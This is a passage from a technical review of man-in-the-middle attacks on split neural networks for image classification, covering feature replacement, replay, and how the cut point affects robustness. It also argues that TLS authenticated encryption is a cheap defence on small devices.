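Xi and Zhu tested four encoder-decoder pairs on 256 × 256 pictures over an error-free link. Their examples include convincing pictures of tigers, dogs and ships, but they give no success rates. They also state that the altered codes keep normal statistics, but their experimental results are only pictures.

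An attacker with the public encoder could more easily encode a real photograph of a tiger and send that code, which would be genuine in every respect. Xi and Zhu's attacks are better if the tiger has to appear in the original scene, for instance in front of the same house.

### Replaying a recorded message

The simplest alternative to AdVAR-DNN is to replay one of the recordings. The attacker already has them, and replay needs no training, no rescaling and no separate model for each cut point. The recording only has to come from the cut point currently in use.

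Random replay should leave about 1% of CIFAR-100 answers correct. That would be about as much damage as AdVAR-DNN did at full strength, and more at VGG19's layer 16. Replay should also produce normal confidence values, because the local part receives genuine features. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class and has a recording of it, the network should assign the recording to that class about as often as it classifies any other picture correctly, which is 78% of the time for AlexNet, 82% for VGG19 and 69% for MobileNet. The VAE did worse than this at all 12 cut points, and far worse at most of them.

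None of the studies tested this baseline. Yousefi and colleagues compare their two ways of mixing codes only with each other, and Yousefi and Debroy use the same attack to test a detector. All ten attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran add a limited perturbation to h. Xi and Zhu compare their attacks with random noise, which is a much weaker baseline than a recording.

A generated message has one advantage over a replayed one, in that it is not an exact copy. A receiver that stored a fingerprint of every past message could recognise a plain replay, but the attacker could defeat that check by adding a little noise to the recording. In Yousefi and Debroy's test on VGG19 cut at layer 20, severe noise reduced accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for passing the features through the VAE.

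Replay also has an advantage against statistical checks, because an unaltered recording is a genuine message. On a noise-free link, Yousefi and Debroy's detector clearly separated AdVAR-DNN's messages from genuine ones.

Mixing could be more useful on video, where replacing one frame with an unrelated one causes a visible jump. An attacker might raise α over several seconds so that the features change gradually from those of an occupied road to those of an empty one. The attacker could also try this without a VAE by averaging the current features with recorded ones. The experiments used single pictures, so they don't show which method would work better.

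## How the cut point and the size of the features affect the risk

The two main studies give opposite advice about where to cut a network to limit the harm from attacks on the link. Zhang and colleagues found features from deep layers harder to attack, while Yousefi and colleagues found them easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues also argue that sending fewer features makes a network safer, up to a point. They support both of their claims with theorems and experiments, but the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems.

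### Information about the class

The theorems use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class Y and the features T it is

I(Y;T) = Σ p(y,t) · log[p(y,t) / (p(y) · p(t))]

where the sum runs over every combination of a class y and a set of feature values t. If the features reveal nothing about the class, p(y,t) equals p(y) · p(t), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. If they always reveal the class, the sum reaches its maximum, which for equally common classes is the logarithm of their number. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The maximum is about 2.30 nats for the ten digits and 6.91 nats for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

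In a split network, information about the class passes along a chain, Y → X → T → Ŷ. The picture X shows something of class Y, the mobile part turns the picture into features T, and the local part turns the features into an answer Ŷ. The data processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can add information about the class:

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

A blurred copy of a photograph, for instance, can't reveal more about the class than the photograph does.

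Information bottleneck theory, which dates from 2000, uses these quantities to define ideal features. It looks for the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(Y;T)

The first term rewards features that discard details of the picture, the second rewards features that keep information about the class, and β sets the balance between them. Despite its name, the theory applies to any layer, even in a network with no narrow layer.

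Zhang and colleagues use I(Y;T) to measure robustness at a layer, because the answer can't contain more information about the class than the features do. But I(Y;T) is only an upper limit on the information in the answer. The local part is a fixed calculation, so it can give the wrong answer even when the features contain everything needed. Suppose an attacker swaps the features of trucks and trees. Anyone who knows about the swap can still tell the class from the features, so I(Y;T) has not changed, but the local part now classifies trucks as trees and trees as trucks.

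### Why features should be harder to attack than pictures

Theorem 2 in the paper compares an attack on the picture with an attack on the features. Let X_adv be the altered picture, T′ the features that the mobile part computes from it, and T_adv the features that an attacker has altered on the link. Zhang and colleagues define distortion as I(X;Y|T), the information about the class that X still offers to someone who already knows T. For a chain Y → X → T, this equals I(X;Y) − I(Y;T). The proof then takes four steps:

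1. The distortion of the picture attack is I(X_adv;Y) − I(Y;T′).
2. The distortion of the feature attack is I(X;Y) − I(Y;T_adv).
3. If the two are equal, then I(Y;T_adv) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(X_adv;Y).
4. The attacker computes X_adv from X, so by the data processing inequality the right-hand side is at least zero.

The features altered on the link therefore keep at least as much information about the class as the features of an altered picture.

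In an invented example, the original picture holds 2.3 nats of information about the class, and both attacks have a distortion of 0.6 nats. The feature attack leaves 1.7 nats. The picture attack first reduces the picture to 1.9 nats, and the mobile part then loses another 0.6, which leaves 1.3. The picture attack leaves 0.4 nats less because the attacker removed that amount from the picture.

The definition of distortion leaves out those 0.4 nats because, for the picture attack, it counts only the later loss in the mobile part. For the feature attack, it counts everything lost since the original picture. Measured from the original picture, the loss is 0.6 nats for the feature attack and 1.0 nats for the picture attack, so the attacks were not equal to begin with. If they had been equal by this measure, both sets of features would hold the same amount of information and the theorem would favour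 neither.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the advantage is. A picture of a truck still shows a truck after a barely visible perturbation, so I(X_adv;Y) should be almost the same as I(X;Y), and the guaranteed advantage is then close to zero. Zhang and colleagues themselves assume, in the argument for their other theorem, that a perturbation leaves the true mutual information unchanged. The theorem therefore can't explain the average gap of 58 percentage points they measured between attacks on pictures and attacks on features.

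The experiments also don't meet the theorem's condition. They give both attackers the same ε, which limits how far each attacker can change the numbers but not how much information about the class those changes remove.

### Extending the argument to depth

Corollary 1 extends Theorem 2 to depth by replacing the picture with the features of an earlier layer. At equal distortion, a perturbation added at layer i − 1 leaves no more information at layer i than one added directly at layer i. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early cuts are more vulnerable. The objections to Theorem 2 also apply to Corollary 1, because the proof is the same.

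They also give an explanation that doesn't depend on the proof. A small loss can grow at each layer it passes through, and a perturbation added early passes through more layers. They cite earlier research on networks that can answer before their last layer, which found that attacked and clean pictures differ less in early layers than in deep ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the same values of ε at every depth, so the scale of the features could make deeper cuts look safer even if they were no more robust. If each layer only doubled its input, for example, a feature of 1 would become 8 after three layers. A change of 0.01 would be 1% of the feature's value before the first layer but about 0.1% after the third. A fairer test would set ε in proportion to how widely the features vary at each cut.

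### The test on handwritten digits

Mutual information is hard to estimate for large networks, so Zhang and colleagues checked their theory on a small one. It has three convolution layers and a linear layer, and it classifies 99.42% of MNIST handwritten digits correctly. They cut it after the second convolution layer and ran PGD with an l∞ budget on the picture and on the features. They then estimated I(Y;T) in five ways. The table includes one of them, CPC, which gives a lower bound.

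| ε | Accuracy, picture attacked | Accuracy, features attacked | Information, picture attacked | Information, features attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.68% | 98.89% | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| 0.04 | 88.79% | 93.40% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.07 | 31.59% | 67.98% | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| 0.10 | 1.22% | 20.58% | 1.51 | 1.81 |

The features were harder to attack than the picture at every ε, and the attacked features kept more information, as the theory predicts. But the extra protection was modest. Attacking the features with ε = 0.09 reduced accuracy to 34.75%, almost as low as attacking the picture with ε = 0.07. An attacker on the link would need an ε only about 30% larger to do the same damage.

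The five estimates of the amount of information differ widely. The two that give upper bounds reached 9.88 and 27.88 nats, although a choice among ten digits can carry at most 2.30 nats. Zhang and colleagues accept all five estimates because the estimates follow the same trend.

The bottom row of the table also shows why I(Y;T) is a poor measure of robustness: the features can keep most of their information about the label even when the network misclassifies them. When the picture was attacked at ε = 0.10, the network was right 1.22% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Yet by the CPC estimate, the features still held at least 1.51 nats, about two-thirds of the maximum. If that estimate is right, a classifier trained on these altered features could be correct at least 45% of the time.

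### Success by depth on ImageNet

In the larger test, Zhang and colleagues cut VGG16 and ResNet152 after the first, third and last of their five blocks. The table gives PGD's success rates on pictures that the networks had classified correctly before the attack.

| Network and ε | Picture | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
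| VGG16, 0.009 | 99.8% | 93.7% | 71.5% | 19.4% |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, 0.009 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 4.9% |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, each deeper cut gave more protection. At the largest, cutting after the first or third block gave almost none, and only cutting after the last block helped substantially. At ε = 0.012, PGD succeeded on 99.0% of pictures and 99.0% of first-block features from ResNet152, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that features are always more robust than the picture.

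The small remainder of the network after the last block probably explains the sharp drop. In ResNet152, the local part would only average each of 2,048 feature maps and apply one linear layer. If no feature moves by more than ε, no average does either, so the truck score's lead over the tree score changes by at most

ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the difference between the two classes' weights for map i. If these differences were typically 0.03, the lead could change by no more than 0.015 × 2,048 × 0.03, or about 0.9. There are no further layers to enlarge the change. VGG16 has three fully connected layers after its last block, which gives a perturbation more room to grow, and there the success rate reached 35.2%. It was also still rising by about eight points with each increase of 0.003 in ε, so a larger budget would presumably have raised it further.

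Cutting ResNet152 just before the average and the linear layer makes little sense. The device would run everything else and then send 100,352 numbers, or 401 kB. If it also took the average, it would send only 2,048 numbers, and if it also ran the linear layer, it could send just the class. A late cut has one advantage for VGG16, because the device could leave the three fully connected layers, which hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights, to the local machine. However, the device would still do over 99% of the multiplications.

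Square Attack, which needs the model's output scores but not its weights, gave a less regular pattern. At ε = 0.015, its success rate on ResNet152 fell from 68.8% after the first block to 21.9% after the third and 0.7% after the last. On VGG16 it was nearly the same after the first and third blocks, at 22.1% and 20.0%, but only 4.5% after the last.

In these tests, the depth of the cut point and the number of features changed together. ResNet152's third block produces 401,408 features, and its last block produces a quarter as many. Having fewer features might therefore account for part of the improvement.

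### The theorem on the number of features

Zhang and colleagues address the number of features in Theorem 1:

I(Y;T_adv) = I*(Y;T) − O(|T| · |Y| / √n)

I* is the information that an ideal version of the network would keep, n is the number of training examples, |Y| is the number of classes and |T| is the number of different values that T can take. The O means the constant in front is unspecified. In the theorem, a narrower bottleneck reduces the second term, which represents how much freedom the attacker has, but it may also reduce I* because the network becomes less accurate.

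The second term comes from a known limit on statistical error. An estimate of mutual information from n random examples is off by at most about |T| · |Y| / √n. Zhang and colleagues reason that an attacker, who wants the information to be as low as possible, pushes it to the bottom of this range. But the limit applies to errors that arise by chance when data is scarce, and an attacker could deliberately remove more or less information than that.

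The limit is also far too loose to be useful here. A bottleneck that sends 2,352 numbers of 8 bits each can produce 256²³⁵² different messages, a number with more than 5,600 digits. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so √n is about 1,130. The theorem's limit on how much the attacker can remove is therefore far above the 6.91 nats that exist. Leaving aside the unspecified constant, the second term falls below 6.91 only if the device can send at most seven different messages.

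The theorem is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Its first half has a simpler justification. Gradient attacks are powerful because they combine the effects of many small changes, and with fewer features the attacker has fewer numbers to change.

### Bottlenecks with 12 and 3 channels

To test the trade-off, Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet152 with no bottleneck, with a 12-channel bottleneck and with a 3-channel one. They used two attacks that need the weights, MIM and PGD, and two that don't, N-Attack and Sign-OPT, each with three budgets. Adding the 12-channel bottleneck reduced the success rates. Narrowing it to 3 channels did not lower them further, and most attacks succeeded more often than with 12 channels. The 3-channel network was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, which is consistent with the theorem.

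MIM at ε = 0.03 was an exception. Its success rate fell from 79.5% with 12 channels to 75.0% with 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs, although the fall is larger than their own estimate of that variation.

Most attacks did better with 3 channels, even though the definition of the budget allows a perturbation only half as long, at equal ε, when there are a quarter as many channels. Retraining with a narrower bottleneck may also have changed the scale of the features, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the width.

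### Six ways of compressing the features

A designer can also shrink h by spending fewer bits on each number. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on ResNet50.

| Method | How it compresses | Fewer numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised bottleneck | Narrow layer trained on the correct classes | Yes |
| Distilled bottleneck | Narrow layer trained to imitate the original network | Yes |
| BottleFit | Narrow layer trained in stages on both goals | Yes |
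| Entropic Student | Narrow layer, then quantization and lossless coding | Yes |
| JPEG | Coarser values for the features' frequencies | No |
| Quantization | Fewer bits for each feature | No |

With ε set to 0.05 and the four bottleneck methods, the success rate on pictures was on average 79 percentage points higher than on features for Square Attack, and 87 points higher for Triangle Attack. With JPEG and quantization, the gap was 56 points for Square Attack and only 0.25 for Triangle Attack. Saving bits without reducing the number of features, as these two methods do, thus gave almost no protection against Triangle Attack. However, the perturbation budget was generous. Under the l2 norm, ε = 0.05 allows a typical change of 0.22 to every number, which for a picture is more than a fifth of the brightness range.

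Zhang and colleagues left gradient attacks out of this comparison because three of the methods (the distilled bottleneck, quantization and Entropic Student) can cause gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation. With gradient masking, a small harmful change exists, but the gradient doesn't help the attacker find it. Rounding can cause this because a tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can often avoid the problem by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were smooth.

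Square Attack and Triangle Attack did so poorly on features that Zhang and colleagues dropped both from the test of bottleneck width. The low success rates against the four bottleneck methods may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attacks as to the features' resistance to attack.

Research on undivided networks gives further reason for caution. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) tested classifiers trained with the information bottleneck objective, which earlier studies had found more robust than adversarially trained ones. The objective alone was not a strong defence against a wider range of white-box attacks, and gradient masking had probably inflated the earlier results. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence whose apparent robustness comes from masking, even though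 it shows none of the five warning signs that testers commonly look for. Because the defence adds random noise inside the network, the paper recommends also testing with attacks that average over the randomness.

These findings don't prove that masking affected the results for 12 and 3 channels. N-Attack and Sign-OPT, which don't use the network's gradient, followed the same pattern as PGD. A stronger test would use gradient attacks adapted to each compression method.

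### The opposite ranking in AdVAR-DNN

Yousefi and colleagues replace h with features from a VAE and conclude that deeper cuts are more vulnerable. Accuracy at full strength can't be used to rank the cuts, because it was 3% or less at almost all of them, but differences appear at lower strengths. The table shows results for VGG19 at α = 0.2, with success rates and confidence values from Yousefi and Debroy and accuracies from the original study.

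| Cut point | Clean accuracy lost to the VAE alone | Clean accuracy lost at α = 0.2 | Loss at α = 0.2, counted from the VAE baseline | Average confidence at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 77% | 83% | 26% | 42% |
| Layer 16 | 39% | 42% | 4% | 64% |
| Layer 18 | 18% | 36% | 21% | 71% |
| Layer 20 | 5% | 49% | 46% | 83% |

The first three columns of results show shares of the accuracy before the VAE or the mixing, not percentage points. The shallowest cut suffered most relative to clean accuracy, because the VAE rebuilt its features so badly, while the deepest cut suffered most relative to the VAE baseline. With either baseline, the losses don't change steadily with depth. Only confidence rises steadily with depth, so the claim that deep cuts are more vulnerable holds best for an attacker who wants the wrong answers to look normal.

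The VAE's reconstructions also improved with depth in VGG19. Layers 16, 18 and 20 all send the same number of features, so size can't explain why the loss due to the VAE alone fell from 39% to 5%. The pattern was weaker in AlexNet and MobileNet, where the deepest of the four cuts was not the best.

Yousefi and Debroy repeated the attack in 2026 and again described deeper cuts as more vulnerable. They used the same networks, cut points and image dataset, so their study is not an independent test of that finding.

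### Why a small change and a replacement favour different cuts

One mechanism could explain both rankings. After a deep cut, few layers remain to enlarge an error in the features, so the local part tolerates small errors. This helps the defender against PGD, whose budget is then too small to change the answer. But it also helps an attacker who uses a VAE, because the generated features always contain errors, and a local part that tolerates them still gives the answer the attacker intended. After an early cut, the errors may grow until the answer is wrong but unpredictable, often with low confidence.

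Deep features also contain less detail that is irrelevant to the class, which probably makes them easier for a VAE to compress into a short code.

The noise experiment by Yousefi and Debroy is consistent with this account. At layer 20 of VGG19, their extreme setting corrupted about 15% of the numbers in half of the messages and lowered overall accuracy by 8.29 percentage points. That is a drop of roughly 17 points among the affected messages, which is small for such heavy damage. But they report this test only for layer 20, so the results don't show whether tolerance grows with depth.

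None of these studies ran both kinds of attack on the same network, and the two groups used different image datasets. A direct test would run PGD and the VAE attack at the same cut points, with PGD's perturbation budget adjusted to the scale of the features.

Replay should be equally effective at every depth. If the attacker sends features recorded from another picture, the local part gives the answer the whole network would give for that other picture, wherever the cut lies. A recording chosen at random contains no information about the new picture's class, so I(Y;T_adv) is zero at every cut.

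### When the attacker has the mobile part

Depth has a different effect if a thief copies the mobile part from a stolen camera and uses it to alter pictures, because a deeper cut gives the thief more of the network. Rossolini and colleagues tested this with universal perturbations of up to 16 levels per colour value, aimed at the class "tench". The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Network | First quarter known | Half known | Three quarters known | All but the final classifier known |
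|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.2% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 12.7% |
| ResNet50 | 19.5% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| VGG16 | 13.3% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

For the first three networks, a deeper cut helped the attacker. Most of the gain for ResNet50 and VGG16 came between the one-quarter and halfway cuts, while for MobileNetV2 the one-quarter cut was already enough. These fractions refer to the network's main blocks. For ViT-S, a transformer with 12 blocks, the cuts came after blocks 1, 4, 6 and 10.

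### Choosing a cut point

No cut point makes a split network safe on an unprotected digital link, because an attacker who can rewrite messages can use replay wherever the network is cut. A designer who can authenticate the messages is free to choose the cut point for speed, battery life and privacy.

The results on small perturbations are more useful where physics limits the attacker, such as when someone adds interference to features sent directly as a radio signal. The l2 budget that Zhang and colleagues use suits this case. If the attacker's average power is limited, sending fewer numbers proportionally reduces the attack's duration and total energy. A late cut with a bottleneck of moderate width should then help, if the device can run that many layers. Designers would still have to test the width for each network, since a bottleneck of 3 channels was worse than one of 12 in ResNet152.

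A late cut is also better for privacy, because pictures are generally harder to reconstruct from deep features. A designer has to weigh this against the harm from theft, since a late cut leaves more of the network on a device that someone can steal.

If the cut can move, the attacker may be able to influence it. A scheduler such as Neurosurgeon chooses the cut partly from the upload bandwidth, and someone on the path can make the bandwidth appear lower by delaying messages. This could push the system towards a cut with a smaller output, for which the attacker has already trained a VAE. It could also backfire, because on a slow enough link the scheduler runs the whole network on the phone and sends no features.

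## Encrypting and authenticating the link

Every attack that changes h in transit depends on the receiving machine accepting a message that the mobile device didn't send. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding to each encrypted message a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. The usual way to apply it is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (González-Escarpeta, García Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the current version, TLS 1.3, allows only authenticated encryption for application data.

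### From shared keys to a rejected message

When a camera sends features to a server over TLS, the process has five steps:

1. The camera and the server agree on shared keys in an exchange called a handshake. Each generates a temporary private key and sends the other a public value derived from it. Both can then compute the same secret, but an eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't. The server also signs the exchange with a long-term key, and a certificate links that key to the server's name.
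2. For each message, the camera forms a nonce, a number that it never uses twice with the same key. TLS derives the nonce from a message counter.
3. The camera encrypts h using the key and the nonce.
4. It computes a 16-byte tag from the key, the nonce and the encrypted message, and sends the tag along with the message.
5. The server computes the tag again. If the two tags differ, it discards the message, and the local part f never receives the features.

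TLS 1.3 completes the handshake in one round trip and requires temporary keys, according to *Layered Performance Analysis of TLS 1.3 Handshakes* (2026). Because the keys are temporary, someone who steals the server's long-term key can't use it to decrypt features recorded earlier.

A common choice for steps 3 to 5 is AES-GCM, which is based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The camera uses AES to turn the nonce and a block number into a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream. It combines this with h by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is a series of 16-byte blocks, c₁ to cₘ. For VGG19 cut at layer 20, a single message would have 25,088 of them. The tag is

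tag = s + ℓ·r + cₘ·r² + … + c₁·rᵐ⁺¹

where ℓ encodes the length of the message, r is a secret number derived from the key, and s is a secret number that changes with the nonce. The addition and multiplication follow the rules of a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. If an attacker adds d to the first block, the correct tag changes by d·rᵐ⁺¹, which the attacker can't compute without r. Guessing an ideal 16-byte tag succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

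The server rejects any change to the features, whatever its size or purpose, from a PGD perturbation of 0.01 per feature to a complete replacement by a VAE. The tag can also cover information that the device sends unencrypted, such as the camera's identity or the cut point, so an attacker can't redirect the features to the wrong layer.

AES-GCM is insecure if a nonce repeats under the same key. The two tags then contain the same secret mask, so an attacker can subtract one tag from the other to cancel the mask, solve for the authentication key and forge new tags. A camera with a fixed key would repeat nonces if its counter restarted at zero after a power cut. TLS avoids the problem by creating new keys for each connection.

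### Why encryption alone is not enough

Without a tag, an attacker can change encrypted features without being able to read them. Suppose the device rounds each feature to an 8-bit index and encrypts it by XOR with a keystream:

| Step | Bits | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | 00000101 | 5 |
| Keystream | 10110010 | |
| Encrypted feature | 10110111 | |
| Attacker flips the first bit | 00110111 | |
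| Server decrypts | 10000101 | 133 |

If the features range from 0 to 10 and each is sent as an 8-bit index, flipping the first bit of an index can change a feature from 0.2 to 5.2. The attacker doesn't know either value but knows that the flip moves the index by 128. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the first bit is the sign, so flipping it in every feature turns the feature vector h into −h. That would almost certainly ruin the network's answer, and the attacker needs neither the key nor the network's weights to do it.

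An attacker who knows the original features h exactly can replace them with any other features h′. The attacker could know h if a camera sends the features of a standard test picture every time it starts. The attacker takes the XOR (⊕) of the encrypted message and h ⊕ h′, and the server decrypts the result to h′. The encryption is designed only to hide h, so it doesn't protect h from changes.

Wi-Fi encryption is also insufficient, even when it works correctly, because it covers only the radio link between the device and the access point, which decrypts the message before passing it on. González-Escarpeta and colleagues describe how an attacker on the same local network can redirect traffic by sending forged address information, and they conclude that designers shouldn't treat the local network as trusted. Wi-Fi encryption has also had flaws, and the KRACK attack, published in 2017, exploited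 one by making devices reuse nonces. TLS between the two end devices would still protect the features in all these cases.

### Counters, replay and late messages

A recorded message has a valid tag, so the server needs a counter to detect a replay. In TLS, the camera and the server each count the messages, and the count is part of the nonce. If an attacker resends message 57 when the server expects message 80, the server checks the tag with the nonce for message 80, and the check fails. A recording from the day before also fails because the keys have changed. TLS therefore stops the replay attack, which moving the cut point could not prevent.

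TLS 1.3 has a mode called 0-RTT, which lets a device that has connected before send data without waiting for the new handshake to finish. This saves time, but González-Escarpeta and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to replay the data. A camera that reconnects for every picture and uses 0-RTT each time could expose all its features to replay. It should wait for the handshake to finish before sending features.

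A counter establishes the order of the messages but not their age. An attacker can hold back message 80 and everything after it for ten seconds, then deliver them all in the right order. Every tag is correct, but the server receives features of the road as it looked ten seconds earlier. A system that steers a vehicle therefore needs a timestamp inside each authenticated message and a rule for discarding old messages.

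### The cost in data

One 16-byte tag adds 0.004% to VGG19's 401 kB of features. TLS adds a little more because it splits data into records of at most 16,384 bytes, each with its own tag, a five-byte header and a one-byte content type. The features fill 25 records, so the overhead is 550 bytes, or 0.14%. For a 12-channel bottleneck that sends 9.4 kB, the overhead is 22 bytes, or 0.23%.

The handshake adds more data. *Bidirectional TLS Handshake Caching for Constrained Industrial IoT Scenarios* (2025) reports that it takes several kilobytes even with the simplest certificates, which make up 57.9% of the handshake messages in TLS 1.3. A camera that sends a picture's features every second over one connection needs only one handshake, but if it wakes once an hour to send 9 kB over a new connection each time, the handshake adds a substantial share to its traffic.

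### The cost of encrypting each message

Yousefi and colleagues say encryption is difficult on small devices because of the energy, computing power and delay involved. This is a reasonable concern for a cheap microcontroller, a single chip with a slow processor and very little memory. *CryptoSRAM* (Zhang and Sadredini, 2025) reports that one such chip, the STM32L562 running at 110 MHz, encrypted 0.876 MB per second with AES-128-GCM in software and 15.8 MB per second with its built-in accelerator. At these speeds, encrypting the features from the earlier examples would take the following times.

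| Features | Size | Software | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 20, 32 bits per number | 401 kB | 458 ms | 25 ms |
| VGG19, layer 20, 8 bits per number | 100 kB | 115 ms | 6 ms |
| 12-channel bottleneck, 32 bits per number | 9.4 kB | 11 ms | 0.6 ms |

Almost half a second is a long delay, but this chip could not realistically produce the 401 kB of features anyway. Its memory holds only 256 KB. VGG19 also needs roughly 20 billion multiplications, nearly all of them before layer 20, which would take about three minutes at one per clock cycle.

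Leaving out part of the protection saves little time. AES in CBC mode, which encrypts but doesn't authenticate, would take 277 ms in software instead of 458 ms, and 23 ms with the accelerator instead of 25 ms. Authenticating the features without encrypting them might not save any time in software, because the chip ran SHA3-256, a hash function designers can use to make authentication tags, at 0.844 MB per second, slightly slower than AES-GCM.

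*Optimizing Split Learning Latency in TinyML-Based IoT Systems* (Jenhani, Bensalem and colleagues, 2025) offers a more realistic comparison. It describes a reduced MobileNetV2 split between two ESP32-S3 boards, which are cheap microcontrollers with Wi-Fi. At the cut point studied most closely, the first board took 3,054 ms to run its layers and the second took 437 ms. The 5,488 feature values, about 5.5 kB at 8 bits each, took 16 to 19 ms to send over TCP, the usual transport protocol beneath TLS. Even at the software speed that Zhang and Sadredini measured on their slower chip, encrypting 5.5 kB would take about 6 ms, or 0.2% of the first board's computing time.

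Encryption can be a bottleneck if the device sends video instead of features. Zhang and Sadredini calculate that an inexpensive camera and microphone produce 18.7 MB of raw data per second, more than the STM32L562 can encrypt even with its accelerator. A split network that sends a few kilobytes per picture stays far below this limit.

### The cost of the handshake

In *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers* (2026), Gillot, Buchanan and Turino timed TLS 1.3 handshakes over a home Wi-Fi network. They tested 36 combinations of key exchange and signature algorithms on four small computers and ran each combination 1,000 times. The table gives the median times for the fastest and slowest combinations on each device.

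| Device | Clock speed | Fastest handshake | Slowest handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Zero | 1 GHz | 14 ms | 36 ms |
| Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W | 150 MHz | 62 ms | 172 ms |
| Raspberry Pi Pico W | 125 MHz | 194 ms | 758 ms |
| ESP32 | 240 MHz | 98 ms | 1,761 ms |

The ESP32 had the slowest handshake despite its relatively high clock speed. The wolfSSL library has no optimised code for one family of algorithms on the ESP32's type of processor. Every ESP32 handshake that didn't use that family took less than 200 ms. An engineer who tested only a slow combination of algorithms could wrongly conclude that the device is too weak for TLS.

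Memory was a harder limit. The Pico W, which has 264 KB, ran out of memory in 15 of the 36 combinations. All 15 used the newer signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The other three devices completed every combination.

The handshake adds little time if a device keeps its connection open. If a camera sends one picture per second for an hour, even the slowest ESP32 handshake adds an average of only half a millisecond per picture. The worst case is a device that reconnects for every picture. Over TCP, Jenhani and colleagues measured 6.2 seconds for the full cycle on their boards, including 2.6 seconds to set up communication. Handshake times like those on the related ESP32 would add between 2% and 28% to the full cycle.

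A handshake also uses little energy. In the fastest combination, the ESP32 used about 14 millijoules per handshake above its idle consumption. If an ESP32-S3 drew only 0.1 watts during its three seconds of neural network computation, it would use about 0.3 joules, more than 20 times as much as the handshake. The slowest combination used 83 millijoules per handshake, so it is a poor choice for a battery-powered device that reconnects often.

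None of these devices is a phone, but the Pi Zero's slowest handshake, 36 ms, is a cautious upper estimate for one, because the Pi Zero has a single core that is much slower than a current phone's processor. By comparison, Kang and colleagues needed 81 ms in 2017 to run AlexNet on a phone's graphics chip.

### Ascon, a standard for small devices

AES does perform poorly on some devices. NIST, the US standards agency, began looking into the problem in 2013. Its *Lightweight Cryptography* describes a search for authenticated encryption for settings in which the performance of its existing standards is "not acceptable". In August 2025, NIST (2025) published the result as SP 800-232, a standard based on a family of algorithms called Ascon. Ascon keeps little data in memory while it works, and its authenticated encryption needs no separate algorithm for the tag.

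Whether Ascon is faster than AES depends on the hardware. *YAVIN* (2026) reports that Ascon was 8 to 20 times as fast as AES in a design that encrypts data inside the memory chip instead of the processor. On a desktop processor with special instructions for AES, AES-GCM is several times as fast as Ascon. For microcontrollers, Atul, Shukla and colleagues (2026) propose a standard procedure for comparing the final version of Ascon with AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. The procedure includes measuring energy use directly.

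NIST's search shows that the resources needed for encryption are a real problem on the smallest devices. But devices too weak for AES are unlikely to run the first layers of an image classifier. Ascon could be useful in a camera whose chip has no AES accelerator. It may reduce the resources needed for encryption there, although encryption already needs far fewer than the neural network.

### Hiding features from the server

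In their 2026 paper, Yousefi and Debroy again argue that conventional security mechanisms are burdensome for small devices. Their examples are fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, and secure multiparty computation, which lets several machines compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other. Both methods are designed to hide the features from the server itself, whereas TLS lets the server read them and hides them from everyone between the server and the device.

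The overheads are also very different. In one test from *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, the device ran the first layers normally, then encrypted the features so that two remote machines could process them homomorphically. Their computation took 99.5% of the total time, and the encryption only 0.4%. In another test, using small medical images, the encrypted traffic was 141 MB per image with one way of splitting the network and 276 MB with another. The smaller figure is about 350 times the size of VGG19's features.

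Homomorphic encryption doesn't stop a man in the middle from altering the features either, because it allows other machines to calculate on encrypted numbers. In common schemes, anyone with the public key can encrypt a perturbation δ and add it to the encryption of the features h, and the server will then process h + δ. A system that uses homomorphic encryption therefore still needs authentication on the link, which would add very little overhead.

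### How many links are unprotected?

Yousefi and colleagues write that devices often send features over unsecured wireless channels without encryption. There is little data to support or refute this. Since few split networks seem to be in use, the best available evidence comes from the protocols and tools that engineers might use to build them.

Some protocols leave protection to the user. MQTT, a common protocol for sensors, doesn't encrypt messages, so a designer has to run it over TLS or something similar. ESPHome, software for home devices, has its own protocol for communicating with a home server. That protocol supports both encrypted and unencrypted connections, so using it doesn't guarantee encryption, as González-Escarpeta and colleagues point out.

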